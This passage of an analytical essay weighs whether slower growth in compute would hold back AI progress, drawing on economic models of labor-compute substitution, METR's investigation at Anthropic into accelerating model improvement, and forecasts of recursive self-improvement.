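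A serious shortage of compute could lower the return much further. In Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra research labor makes up for missing compute. If it is high, a company with many AI researchers can manage with few chips, but if it is near zero, adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more chips to test their ideas.

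In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, research labor and compute are strong substitutes. But when they accounted for the growing compute demands of frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity of substitution was about zero, meaning that more labor could not make up for a lack of compute. How well labor can replace compute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which is uncertain for methods that depend on scale. If training runs stop growing, the experiments that imitate them don't have to grow either, which would ease the constraint somewhat.

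Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed stock of chips could therefore run more experiments each year. This would ease the bottleneck unless the compute needed to test new ideas grows faster than efficiency improves.

AI progress can add to research both by allowing more copies of the same AI researcher and by making later models more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects, treating greater capability as a reduction in the share of research tasks that only people can do. However, its model leaves out how a lack of compute for training or experiments could hold research back, which is the main issue in a slowdown.

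In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn make research more productive. They calculated that for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 60% of the required gain. They say this estimate has been rising, and that both numbers are very uncertain.

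Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. If the code already reaches half the chip's maximum speed, further work can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on parts of the research where AI helps less, so the acceleration would be short-lived.

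### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best available test of these arguments. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

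METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This contradicts the slowdown model, in which progress can't speed up unless compute does.

The result surprised some people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the METR investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the pace of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. METR's central estimate is still short of a tripling, but there are three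 years left.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable models have added much more research labor than he expected, and that labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but not the one he finds most plausible, in which a bottleneck appears later.

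If METR has correctly identified the cause, Davidson is right that research labor must have some use even without proportionally more chips. But outsiders can't check whether METR is correct because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's compute also kept growing quickly throughout the period, and its spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year, partly to serve customers. The investigation therefore suggests that AI labor can speed up progress while compute is growing at its usual rate. Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI labor keeps growing but compute doesn't. OpenAI's steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't show this either, since larger training runs may have caused part of it.

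The pace may also be hard to sustain. Cotra points out that new ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI currently speeds up their own work about 12-fold. Cotra reckons that a simple extrapolation in which the gains compound would lead to superintelligence within a year, though this assumes that no bottleneck appears.

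### What would favor each view

The disagreement is mainly about how slower growth in compute would affect progress in methods. In the following table, efficiency has been improving threefold a year, and compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year.

| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No slowdown | 5 | 3 | 15 |
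| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Methods improve at the old rate | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI doubles the pace of methods | 2.5 | 9 | 23 |

If AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which methods improve and keeps doing so, progress would be faster after compute growth slows than before. If improvement in methods depends on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute would grow less than a third as much each year as it does now.

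A slowdown should therefore produce clearly different results within a few years. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year and methods slowed in proportion, the rise should drop to about 8 points a year. If the score kept rising by about 14 points a year, especially for two or three years, that would favor the view that AI research can replace extra compute. One good year wouldn't be enough, because a company might be using up methods it developed when compute was growing faster.

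Test scores alone may not show whether AI progress is slowing. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AI could also keep improving at tasks that a program can check while other work lags behind. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that would be enough to keep algorithmic progress accelerating without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

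The companies' internal figures would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The bottleneck argument would be weakened if efficiency at a fixed amount of compute kept improving at an increasing rate while spending on experiments stayed level. It would gain support if AI labor kept multiplying but efficiency gains did not speed up, or if researchers increasingly had to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to measure how well labor substitutes for compute.

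The cause of a slowdown also affects how well it tests compute's contribution to progress. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, so disappointing models could lead investors to cut spending on compute. Compute and progress would then slow together even if compute had little to do with the disappointment. A delay unrelated to the models, such as a late power connection or an interruption in chip production, would be a much fairer test.
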